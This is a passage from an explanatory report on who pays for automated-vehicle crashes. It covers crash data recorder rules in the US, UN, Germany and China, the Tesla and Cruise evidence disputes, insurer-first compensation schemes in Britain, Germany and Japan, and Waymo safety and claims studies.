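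The US standard also does not require the recorder to save whether software was driving. The IEEE, an engineers' association, asked NHTSA to adopt the IEEE's standard for recording that information. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the rule it had proposed. It said that, for now, it would treat recorders that save this information separately from those the US standard covers.

### Recording who was in control

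UN Regulation 157, the standard for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD records the event, date and time whenever the lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. For some events it also records the reason, such as the driver overriding the system by steering.

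In the handover described earlier, where a car asks a woman to take over while she is watching a film, the log would record when the car made the request and whether she had taken control before the crash. But the regulation only requires times accurate to within a second. If the crash came about ten seconds after the request, the log might not show whether it happened before or after the deadline.

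The *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN body that writes vehicle rules, recommends recording continuous data on the car's movement and sensor information around a collision, as well as time-stamped events. According to UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025), a working party agreed in June 2025 to submit the guidance for endorsement and discussed how to write recorder requirements into the new UN rules on automated driving.

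Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required Level 3 cars to store the time and position when control passes between driver and system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when it has a technical fault. Whoever holds the data must delete them after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The three-year period can end before an injured person's claim expires. If a car injures someone on 1 February 2027, the holder must delete the data in February 2030, but the victim's claim ordinarily does not expire until the end of that year.

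For Level 4 cars, the 2021 amendments require the keeper to store the data, and the manufacturer to build the car so that the keeper can. The list of data is much longer and includes speed, acceleration, weather, software status, the quality of the network connection and any commands sent to the car from outside. The keeper must save these data when an accident or near miss occurs, when the technical supervisor intervenes, or when the car swerves unexpectedly. An injured person can ask the keeper for the data she needs for her claim.

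### China's recorder standard

China's mandatory standard, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires more than either the US rule or UN Regulation 157. One of its purposes is to provide a technical basis for deciding liability, according to SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data*, a notice from a European standards office in China.

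The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), the final standard, allows two recorder designs. A Type I recorder saves data from the period around a crash or near miss, and a Type II recorder saves data continuously while the system is on. Cars and light vans may have either type, but buses and heavier trucks must have Type II.

The detailed figures below come from the consultation draft, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, and may have changed in the final text:

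- A Type I recorder stores at least five events, each starting 15 seconds beforehand, or when the system switched on if that was later.
- A Type II recorder stores at least eight hours of driving.
- Both store at least 2,500 time stamps for events such as takeover requests.
- They save the car's speed and the type, position and relative speed of detected objects ten times a second, and outside images four times a second.
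- If the system may need a human to take over, they also save whether that person is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and able to take over.

A Type I recorder also saves data when the system commands braking harder than 5 m/s², and the final standard keeps this trigger. The car in the pedestrian's crash brakes at about 7 m/s², so the recorder would save the 15 seconds before braking begins, even though the impact is too gentle to trigger an American recorder.

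The draft has gaps. It requires only the most probable type for each object, so the record might show that the software classified a pedestrian as a bicycle, but not that it rated a person as almost as likely. The recorder needs room for only nine objects, and a busy street can easily have more. Recording may also end when the automated system switches off. If that happened a second before impact, the rest of the crash might be missing unless an event data recorder had saved it.

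The standard sets out how a recorder must work, and a separate voluntary standard, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), requires every vehicle with an automated driving system to have one. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) reports that a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems will replace the voluntary one on 1 July 2027. Separate recording requirements for driver assistance take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). These will affect far more cars, since most Chinese cars with any automation are still at Level 2.

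A September 2026 opinion from the Supreme People's Court already lets Chinese judges require manufacturers, sellers, operators and others who control the data to produce "true and complete" records when a court needs them to find the cause of a crash. The opinion covers driver assistance as well as automated driving, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. Unlike the police powers in the draft traffic law, the courts' power does not depend on new legislation.

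### Two seconds of the pedestrian's crash

The manufacturer's logs can contain far more than any of these recorders must save, including full video, radar and laser measurements, every label the software gave an object, the path it expected the object to take, and the commands it sent to the brakes. How much of this data survives depends largely on the company. A robotaxi firm may keep hours of it for its engineers to learn from, while a privately owned car may send the manufacturer only a short clip.

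The table below is an invented log of the pedestrian's crash, using the earlier figures. The car is travelling at 50 km/h when the pedestrian becomes visible 25 metres ahead, and it starts braking 1.2 seconds later. UN Regulation 157 would not apply to a city robotaxi, so the Regulation 157 column assumes the operator has fitted a similar recorder. The event data recorder column assumes something triggered that recorder.

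| Time before impact | What happens | Event data recorder (2 readings a second) | DSSAD | Manufacturer's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | The system switches on | Nothing | "Activated", with the time | Activation and software version |
| 1.9 seconds | She becomes visible | 50 km/h, brake off | Nothing | Video of her; label "unknown object" |
| 1.4 seconds | The faster alternative system would brake | 50 km/h, brake off | Nothing | Label changes to "bicycle" |
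| 0.7 seconds | The car starts to brake | Brake on by the next reading | "Emergency manoeuvre", to the nearest second | Label changes to "pedestrian"; brake command |
| 0 | The car hits her | About 31 km/h | "Collision", if detected | Video and speed at impact |

The event data recorder is good evidence of speed, but not of how long the car took to brake after she became visible. Its readings show only that the brake came on between 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact, and it has no record of when she became visible. If a shop's security camera captured that moment, the delay would be between 0.9 and 1.4 seconds.

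Under a footnote to the 2024 rule, a reading labelled one second before the crash can come from any time between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact itself. Ten readings a second would show the order of events much better, but an expert would still have to allow for this uncertainty in timing.

The DSSAD shows that software was driving, so the pedestrian need not argue about whether a human driver was careless. But its timestamps are accurate only to the second, so they cannot be used to distinguish a delay of 1.2 seconds from one of 0.5 seconds.

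Only the manufacturer's log shows both the 1.2-second delay and its likely cause, the software's slowness to recognise a person. If the log includes the raw sensor data, her expert could also run another version of the software on that data to see when it would have braked. This is probably the best use of the data in a dispute about design, because it tests a proposed alternative on the crash that injured her. The expert would need the manufacturer's software as well as its data, and the manufacturer can object that the alternative would have braked needlessly for plastic bags on other nights.

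None of these records proves a defect by itself. Even the most complete log shows only that the delay was 1.2 seconds, and the court must still decide whether that was too slow.

### A full accelerator in Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight across a T-junction in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported four days after the crash that the software's role was still unclear. By then Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, had posted on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. According to his post, quoted in Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), the car reached 73 mph and the driver was still pressing the pedal after the crash.

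*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report of 15 July, describes a crash in which the driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 driver-assistance system separate from Autopilot. Data from the car showed that he then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, and the road's speed limit was 30 mph.

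This is strong evidence against the simplest claim, that the software accelerated into the house by itself. Fortune (2026) said the findings suggested the software was not to blame. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* went further in its summary, stating that the NTSB had found the driver caused the crash, but the board is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause.

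Pedal data show how far the accelerator moved but not why the driver pressed it. The Next Web reported that the driver told police he had passed out. It also reported that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". A driver can hold the accelerator down because he is unconscious, mistakes it for the brake, or wants to go faster. Medical evidence and the timing of the pedal movements may help investigators choose between these explanations.

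A driver's override does not necessarily end a claim against the manufacturer. In *Benavides*, the driver, George McGee, was pressing the accelerator, but the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, he never pressed it more than 20% of the way, and Autopilot kept steering. Agreement on those facts did not settle the dispute over the emergency brakes, and the car reported no cause for Autopilot's shutdown at the last moment. Even with a precise record of a car's actions, experts may disagree about whether its design caused them.

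### The missing data in Benavides

An ordinary event data recorder does not save what the car detected around it, so the claimants in *Benavides* needed data from the Autopilot computer. The parties fought over that data for years.

According to the claimants, the car sent a package of crash data, including video, to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told them it did not have the data. Their forensic expert later recovered traces of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the file on its own servers. Tesla denied hiding anything and said it had made a mistake.

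Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this was concealment or poor record-keeping. The dispute may still have been expensive for Tesla, since Marquette University Law School discusses it alongside the punitive award.

Three days after the Texas crash, a Tesla executive published data that helped the company, whereas the *Benavides* claimants needed a forensic expert to establish that data useful to them existed. A manufacturer that controls the only full record can choose which facts become public first, even if everything it publishes is true.

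### When evidence disappears

In US federal courts, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit. A company whose car has just badly injured someone can usually foresee one immediately. What happens if the data disappear depends on the reason and on whether the loss matters:

- If another copy exists, the rule on lost data does not apply, though the court can still punish a party that broke a disclosure order.
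- If the company was careless and the loss harms the claimant's case, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing file.
- If the company meant to deprive the claimant of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavourable, or even decide the case against the company.

The strongest sanctions require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a company says its software deletes old files automatically. The European presumption of a defect is easier to use because it does not depend on intent.

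If the car overwrote the data before anyone could foresee a claim, the company has usually done nothing wrong and the claimant has no remedy for the loss. Such a loss is less likely after a serious injury than after a minor one that shows up a week later. The pedestrian's lawyer should write to the operator and the manufacturer within days, asking them to preserve the recorders, video, software version and any messages between the car and its remote assistants. Someone with a minor injury and no lawyer may not know that these records exist.

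### What companies must report, and what Cruise left out

In the US, a 2021 order also requires named manufacturers and operators to report some crashes to NHTSA, whether or not anyone sues. The order applies if an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid reporting because its system switched off at the last moment. NHTSA originally required a first report of a serious crash within a day, but extended the deadline to five days in June 2025. California separately requires companies testing automated cars to report collisions within ten days.

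The crash reports that companies file with NHTSA give the public some idea of how often these systems crash, but they are weak evidence in an individual claim. The company writes the description, can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential, and does not have to attach its logs. A report is also not a finding of fault. Comparisons between companies are unreliable because a firm whose cars are constantly online learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain.

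A crash involving a Cruise car showed how much the system relies on honesty. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first report to NHTSA and out of its early press statements, which emphasised the human driver. In meetings with officials, employees played or tried to play a video of the whole event, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise blamed bad leadership and poor judgement, and said the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

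The consequences came from several directions:

| Authority | Action |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Penalty of $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Penalty of $1.5 million and closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | Criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report |

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the $2.1 million in penalties. The company had to stop driverless service, and its owner, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

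Cruise had video of what the car had done, but officials relied on the company to tell them what to look for, so a better recorder would have made no difference to them. A rule requiring companies to submit the full recording with their first report would have helped more, though officials would then need the staff to watch it.

### Who owns the data

Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee. Other people generally need consent, a court order or another legal exception to retrieve the data. This protects motorists from insurers and strangers who might download their data without permission. It does less for a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, because the robotaxi's owner is probably the company she wants to sue, and she will need a court order if it refuses consent. The Act covers only event data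 recorders, so it does not determine who owns the video on a manufacturer's servers.

That video raises the harder privacy questions. A robotaxi films everyone it passes without their consent. A recorder that saves the driver's condition may show that he was asleep, which can help a victim but intrudes on the driver's privacy. Longer storage makes both problems worse. Germany's deletion deadlines limit the harm, but some evidence is lost as a result.

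In Europe, privacy law may also help an injured person get the data. People have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and footage of an injured pedestrian could qualify if the company can identify her in it. She could request it before deciding whether to sue. The right would probably not cover the software's internal commands, and the company may have to blur other people before releasing the footage.

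### Proving that nobody changed the file

A court also has to know that the file in evidence is the one the car saved. This is fairly simple with an event data recorder, since downloading the data leaves the original unchanged and another expert can repeat the download. For a manufacturer's log, the usual method is a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one speed reading from 50 to 49 produces a completely different code. If the hash of the file in court matches the hash taken after the crash, the files are almost certainly identical. US federal courts accept a qualified person's written certificate that the hashes match, so the claimant may not need a witness to testify about it in person.

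Tampering can also happen inside the car. The IEEE group warned NHTSA that outsiders could delete or copy crash data through the diagnostic port, and proposed locking the data with encrypted digital keys while preserving the owner's access to the data. The Chinese draft requires recorders to prevent alteration, deletion and forgery, and to log any attempt that damages the data. Under the draft, third parties must also be able to extract the data, using either the manufacturer's published instructions or a standard connection.

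Locks like these do not remove the conflict of interest when the manufacturer designs the recorder and holds the keys. One proposal is to have the car send a hash of its crash data to an independent body within seconds. Another is to include the previous hash in each new one, so that nobody can remove an entry from the middle without breaking the chain. German insurers have argued for going further and having a neutral trustee hold the data itself and release it to anyone with a legal right to see it.

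A hash shows that a file has not changed since someone calculated the hash, but not that the file was accurate or complete to begin with. If the software never saved the label "bicycle", the label will be missing from the record even if the hash matches. A car that loses power or its network connection may not send a record at all.

A trustee would make it harder for a company to claim that it could not find the data. But the trustee would hold records of the movements of millions of people in one place, which would attract hackers and police requests, and somebody would have to pay for it. The trustee would also still need the manufacturer's software to interpret the files. Depositing only the hash avoids most of these problems and seems the better first step, provided that the law also requires the manufacturer to keep the file and penalises it for failing to produce one that matches the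 hash.

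## Insurers that pay first and recover later

If a crash victim is unlikely to prove a defect, the law can make an insurer pay her first and leave the insurer to seek repayment from the manufacturer afterwards. Britain passed a statute to do this in 2018. Germany and Japan reach a similar result through much older rules on the liability of people who keep or operate cars.

### What a British insurer has to pay

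The British rules are in *Automated vehicles* (2022), the first part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer is liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a public road and someone suffers damage as a result. The pedestrian in the hypothetical crash would claim from the car's insurer without having to show that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer could not use the terms of the policy to avoid paying her.

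If a pedestrian lost $1 million and was 10% to blame for crossing against the signal, the insurer would owe her $900,000. Courts normally make this reduction by comparing the fault of two people, which is difficult when the car was driving itself. The Act therefore requires courts to treat the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault.

The Act sets no upper limit for injuries. For property damage, it uses the compulsory motor insurance limit of £1.2 million per accident, and it excludes damage to the automated car itself.

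People inside the car can claim too. Compulsory motor insurance normally pays nothing to a driver who injures only herself, but the Act covers an insured person who is injured when her car hits a bridge while driving itself. She loses this protection if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate, for example in fog it could not handle. If a software error also contributed, the accident was not wholly due to her negligence, so a court could reduce her award but not deny it.

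The Act makes the owner of an uninsured car liable only if the owner is exempt from compulsory insurance, such as certain public bodies and the Crown. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills omits this limit when it summarises the Act as making the owner liable if the car has no insurance. Someone hit by a private car whose owner failed to insure it would need an ordinary lawsuit or help from an industry-funded pool.

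### What "caused by" requires

The Act gives little detail on causation, except that it covers accidents "partly caused" by an automated vehicle and chains of related accidents. If an automated car brakes hard for a plastic bag, and a van behind it swerves and hits a cyclist, the cyclist could claim from the car's insurer even if the van was following too closely. But if a motorcyclist rides into an automated car waiting at a red light, the car has not caused the collision in the ordinary sense.

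The pedestrian's crash is harder to classify. On a broad reading, the car caused her injuries because it ran into her. On a narrow reading, she would have to show that something was wrong with how it drove, and the insurer would reply that a careful human would have braked 0.3 seconds later and hit her harder. The narrow reading would bring back much of the argument about defects that the Act was meant to spare her. The broad reading fits the text better because the section on insurers does not mention fault and a separate section covers the victim's own share of the blame.

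Under the broad reading, the pedestrian would recover $900,000 if she were hit by an automated car that drove slightly better than a careful human. This is odd, because she would recover nothing if the careful human had hit her, since nobody would have been negligent.

### Missed updates and altered software

An insurer can limit its liability for accidents that result directly from either of two things:

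- software alterations that the policy prohibits, if an insured person made them or knew about them;
- failure to install a safety-critical update, if an insured person knew, or ought to have known, that it was safety-critical.

These exceptions never reduce what the pedestrian receives. Suppose the car's owner had ignored a message about an urgent braking update for three weeks, and the update would have prevented the crash. The insurer would still pay the pedestrian $900,000 and could then recover the money from the owner, as far as the policy allows. Few motorists could repay that much, so the insurer would bear most of the loss. The exceptions matter more if the owner was injured in the car, because the insurer can then deny the owner's own claim.

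If a family member is insured to use the car but does not hold the policy, the exception for altered software applies to them only if they knew the policy prohibited the alteration.

### What the 2024 Act changes

Under the 2018 Act, a vehicle counts as automated only if the government has put it on an official list. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with the authorisation process described earlier and changes two definitions.

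The first is the meaning of "driving itself". At present, a car is driving itself if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. This could lead to arguments about how much monitoring a system needs. Under the new definition, the car only has to be travelling with an authorised feature engaged, which the car's data should show.

The second change is that a court will ask whether an insured person was using the vehicle, rather than whether the vehicle was insured. For an empty robotaxi, that person would presumably be the company running the service.

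The 2024 Act also allows the government to share information from self-driving entities and licensed operators with private businesses, including insurers, though Kennedys' commentary, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, notes that the details were left for later. This information could be very important to an insurer trying to recover what it paid a victim. The Act's redress notices can cover losses too slight for an insurance claim. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, these losses include "inconvenience" and "annoyance".

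The 2018 insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but the amendments do not appear to be, because the official text of *Automated vehicles* still had the old wording in July 2026. The government does not appear to have listed any vehicle. If it has not, no victim has yet been able to use the scheme, and no court has had to decide what "caused by" means.

### Keepers in Germany and operators in Japan

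Germany has no special insurance scheme for automated cars because it has less need for one. Under its Road Traffic Act, the keeper is liable if a vehicle injures someone while in operation, whether or not anybody drove badly. The main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a landslide. A pedestrian stepping into the road is too ordinary to qualify, and so is a software error. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, and any fault of her own reduces the award, as in Britain.

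Germany caps this strict liability but doubled the caps for accidents caused by automated driving, from €5 million to €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident, and from €1 million to €2 million for property damage. The pedestrian's loss is far below both injury caps. The higher one would matter if an automated bus crashed with thirty people on board.

German law protects the person in the driving seat less well than the British Act does. The keeper's strict liability does not cover someone who was helping to operate the vehicle. At Level 3, the person who switches on the system still counts as the driver, so if the car injures her, she probably has to claim from the manufacturer or rely on her own accident insurance.

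Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955 makes the person or firm that operates a car for its own benefit pay for deaths and injuries. The operator escapes only by proving all of the following:

- The operator and the driver took proper care.
- The victim, or some third party, was at fault.
- The car had no structural defect or malfunction.

The last condition matters most for automated cars. Even if a robotaxi company showed that it had maintained the car perfectly and that the pedestrian had crossed against the signal, it would still have to prove that slow software was not a defect. If the experts disagreed and the court could not decide, the company would lose.

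The Japanese rule does not cover property damage, and compulsory insurance payments are capped, at ¥40 million for the most severe permanent disabilities. Voluntary insurance usually covers the rest. In 2018 a transport ministry panel recommended keeping the rule for Level 3 and Level 4 cars while they share the roads with ordinary traffic. The panel also said insurers would need an effective way to recover money from manufacturers.

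### Fault and no-fault states in America

Most American states use fault-based insurance, so the insurer owes an injured pedestrian nothing until it settles or she proves that someone it covers is liable. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) counts 38 states with rules on liability insurance for automated vehicles. The minimums range from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. These rules ensure that money is available if she wins.

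About a dozen states have no-fault insurance, which pays for some injuries regardless of who was responsible. If a car hits a pedestrian in New York, the car's insurer typically pays up to $50,000 for her medical bills, most of her lost earnings and some other expenses. She can sue for further financial losses, and for pain and suffering if her injury is serious enough.

No-fault insurance would work well for a pedestrian with a broken wrist and $20,000 in bills and lost pay, since nobody would have to examine the software. But someone who lost $1 million would still have to prove negligence or a defect to recover the remaining $950,000.

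### Who loses when nobody can explain the crash

Suppose the logs are incomplete and the experts cannot agree whether the late braking was a defect. The table shows who would bear the loss, assuming that British courts adopt the broad reading of "caused by" and that the companies in Germany and Japan have enough insurance.

| Place | What the pedestrian must show to be paid | Who bears the loss if the cause stays unknown |
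|---|---|---|
| Britain | The car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident | The car's insurer |
| Germany | The car injured her while in operation | The keeper's insurer |
| Japan | The operation of the car injured her | The operator's insurers |
| New York | For the first $50,000, that the car injured her; for the rest, negligence or a defect | The no-fault insurer up to $50,000, then the pedestrian |
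| California | Negligence or a defect | The pedestrian |

In the first three countries, the burden of proving a defect has little effect on whether she is paid. It mainly affects whether her insurer can recover the payment from the manufacturer. A mistake there makes one large company pay what another should have paid, which is much less serious than leaving an injured person without compensation.

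In Britain, the pedestrian still needs evidence that the car was driving itself, and this could decide her claim. If the system was off and a human took 1.2 seconds to brake, the driver was probably not negligent and she would get nothing. A simple record of when the system switched on and off would therefore help her more than the detailed logs, which matter mostly to the insurer.

### How recourse works

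Once a judgment, an arbitration or an enforceable agreement settles the amount the British insurer owes, anyone else who was liable to the victim is "under the same liability" to the insurer. The insurer then has two years to sue. Its claim is no stronger than the victim's, so it must prove negligence or a defect just as she would have had to.

Suppose the manufacturer was 60% responsible for a badly placed sensor and the repairer 30% for a misaligned camera. Since either firm would have been liable to the pedestrian for the full $900,000, the insurer can claim it all from the manufacturer, which must then pursue the repairer. If the insurer had persuaded her to settle for $700,000 and then recovered $900,000, it would have to pass the extra $200,000 on to her, so an insurer cannot profit from settling with a victim for a low sum.

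In the crash described earlier, the insurer is unlikely to recover what it paid, because the car braked sooner than a careful human would have. A court could easily find that the insurer had to pay the pedestrian but that the car was not defective. The insurer would then bear the cost even though no one had done anything wrong.

The EU's new product liability directive lets an insurer that has taken over a victim's claim use the same disclosure rules and presumptions as the victim. One of those presumptions applies only if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the case, and a court may be less ready to accept that a large insurer with its own engineers faces such difficulty.

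### Whether insurers will sue

An insurer will sue when it expects to recover more than it spends. Suppose that investigating a suspected software defect costs $200,000, each claim based on the defect costs another $5,000 to pursue, and the insurer has a 50% chance of proving the defect.

| Claims from the same defect | Expected recovery | Cost | Worth suing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $900,000 | $450,000 | $205,000 | Yes |
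| One of $20,000 | $10,000 | $205,000 | No |
| 40 of $20,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | Breaks even |
| 100 of $20,000 | $1 million | $700,000 | Yes |

An insurer has an advantage over a single victim because it can spread the cost of one investigation over many claims. But an insurer with a tenth of the market would need about 400 similar crashes across the whole fleet to have 40 claims of its own. If a presumption raised its chance of success to 75%, it would need only 20 claims instead of 40. The table understates the risk in England, where the losing side usually has to pay much of the winner's legal costs.

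Insurers may not yet have the skills for this work. In *Intact’s Scaife unpicks software liability in motor claims* (Hughes, 2026), Jess Scaife of the insurer Intact says that motor insurers are not ready for the liability and recovery problems that automated vehicles will bring.

A standing agreement between insurers and a manufacturer would be cheaper than suing. Motor insurers already use such agreements to settle small disputes among themselves. A manufacturer could promise to reimburse, say, 60% of every claim that arises while its system is driving. The manufacturer would save legal costs and avoid a public finding that its software was defective. The public would learn less about the software than it would from a trial, but that is already true when the parties settle.

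After a robotaxi crash, the insurer that pays may have no separate company worth suing to recover its money. According to PYMNTS, Allianz Partners will provide Waymo with both fleet insurance and product liability insurance for its launches in London and Munich. If Waymo's software causes a crash there, Allianz could end up recovering the fleet policy's payout from its own product liability policy. Waymo's future premiums should still reflect its crashes whichever policy pays for them, which makes the lack of outside recovery less of a problem.

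### What happens to premiums

If insurers do not recover from manufacturers, car owners pay for software defects through their premiums. Even if insurers do recover, owners would pay for at least some of the defects, because manufacturers can raise car prices to cover the reimbursements. The larger effect of recovery is that it gives manufacturers a reason to fix the software.

Suppose a defect in a model with 100,000 cars on the road causes 50 crashes a year, at an average cost of $40,000. That is $2 million a year, or $20 per car. Fixing the defect would cost the manufacturer $5 million. If insurers recover every claim from the manufacturer, the fix pays for itself in two and a half years. If they recover nothing, the manufacturer loses money only if buyers notice that the model costs $20 a year more to insure. Buyers would have even less reason to notice if insurers spread the cost over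 two million policies, at $1 each.

Insurers can preserve some of the incentive by charging different premiums for different models and software versions. This works best when crash rates differ widely. A system that crashes twice as often as its rivals would soon be expensive to insure, but a rare defect would barely change the average crash rate used to set the premium.

If automated cars prevented most crashes, owners could pay lower premiums than they do now, even if insurers never recovered anything.

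### What Waymo's claims show

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on the first comparisons of driverless cars and human drivers based on insurance claims. Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims over 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), there were 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for privately owned cars insured in the same postal areas. That is about three claims over the 3.8 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 12. The comparison relied on estimates of how far the insured people drove, which, according to the same review, may be wrong.

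The second study covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Its human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles of driving, according to Waymo (2024). Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives the results, including a comparison with newer cars that have driver assistance:

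| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Reduction against all human-driven cars | Reduction against the latest human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 92% | 90% |

The comparison with newer cars is more useful, because someone who does not take a robotaxi may well be in a modern car with automatic emergency braking. Using it changed the results surprisingly little.

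The fleet had two injury claims, and human drivers would have had about 25 over the same distance. Although two is a small number, luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because a fleet that averaged seven claims over that distance would have only a 3% chance of getting two or fewer. The study is a weaker guide to other companies, other cities and later software. Liability claims measure legal responsibility as well as safety, and the figures would leave out anyone who gave up because a claim against a robotaxi company seemed too difficult.

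Researchers still cite these claims results. Jang used them in June 2026 and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) used them in October, although Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by February. Newer studies mostly count crashes instead of claims.

### The 2026 assessment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06.

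Companies report scrapes that an ordinary motorist would never mention to the police, and this was the main difficulty. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal records and removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736 crashes across several companies. They then read each crash description and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of them, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

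These judgements were subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree or all three had to discuss the case. Many of Waymo's cars were also empty, so fewer people could be hurt and the injury figure looks somewhat better than it would for full cars. The human figures included all kinds of vehicles at all times of day.

For an insurer, the differences between cities may matter more than the overall result:

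| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, from a small sample |

An insurer that based its San Francisco premium on Phoenix would charge far too little.

The study counts every crash a car was involved in, whoever caused it, while a liability insurer pays for only some of them. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and being rear-ended is usually the other driver's fault. The saving for a liability insurer could therefore be larger than 68%.

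### Why insurers say they need more data

NAMIC, a trade association whose members write 53% of US motor insurance, wants insurers to have credible loss data before they charge less for automated miles. It said that they still needed data on how often self-driving cars crash, how severe the losses are, what causes them and what repairs cost. Washington (2026) reported NAMIC's position in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* about two weeks before IIHS announced its results.

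The IIHS study largely answers the first question for one company in four cities, but it does not give the cost of a claim. Repairs were already 96% more expensive than in 2009, according to NAMIC, and a minor bump can destroy an expensive sensor. Other companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates.

The *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), submitted to a Senate committee in February, questioned whether industry-reported data were complete and reliable. It supported a bill that would make companies report their total mileage and every collision that injures another road user. IIHS also thinks the federal system is inadequate, and its researchers say that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Insurers have a commercial interest in getting these data for free, but the request is reasonable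 because the public needs the same figures to judge whether the cars are safe.

### How to price a mile

Even good data from one city are only a partial guide to the next. Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, deal with this by giving each city's own record a weight, Z, between 0 and 1:

estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

In the standard version, Z = w / (w + K), where w is the amount of driving in the city. K is large when claims vary a lot by chance and small when cities really differ.

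Jang applied a more elaborate version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles. The weights given to the four cities' own records were between 0.12 and 0.46. For example, if a city has had two crashes per million miles and the average is five, an insurer using a weight of 0.46 would assume a rate of about 3.6. With a weight of 0.12, it would assume about 4.6, so the city's good record would barely reduce the premium there.

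Software updates also make it harder for an insurer to estimate a fleet's crash risk. A city's drivers change slowly, but a new release can make every car in the fleet safer or more dangerous overnight. The insurer has little data on the latest version, and if it adds miles driven with earlier versions, some of its data describe software the cars no longer use.

The size of claims may also change. Suppose human drivers cause four claims per million miles at $20,000 each, a total of $80,000. An automated fleet with 90% fewer claims would cost as much to insure if the average claim rose to $200,000. Actuarial Review, the magazine of an actuaries' society, cites the verdict against Tesla as a sign that claims may become larger as they move from motor insurance to product liability. Requiring insurers to pay without proof of a defect would reduce legal costs and keep most victims' claims from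 reaching the juries that award punitive damages.

Some insurers have set prices anyway. Lemonade roughly halves its per-mile price for Tesla owners while Full Self-Driving is on, according to PYMNTS. Because that system is driver assistance, the price reflects the combined risk of a human and a computer. The discount is therefore of little use for estimating what a mile should cost without a human driver.

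## How much the manufacturer should answer for

An insurer that has paid a crash victim usually has to prove a defect to recover the money from the manufacturer. Some scholars would keep this rule, while others would replace it, mostly to increase manufacturers' liability. Bills in Florida and Congress would reduce that liability.

### Four rules for one crash

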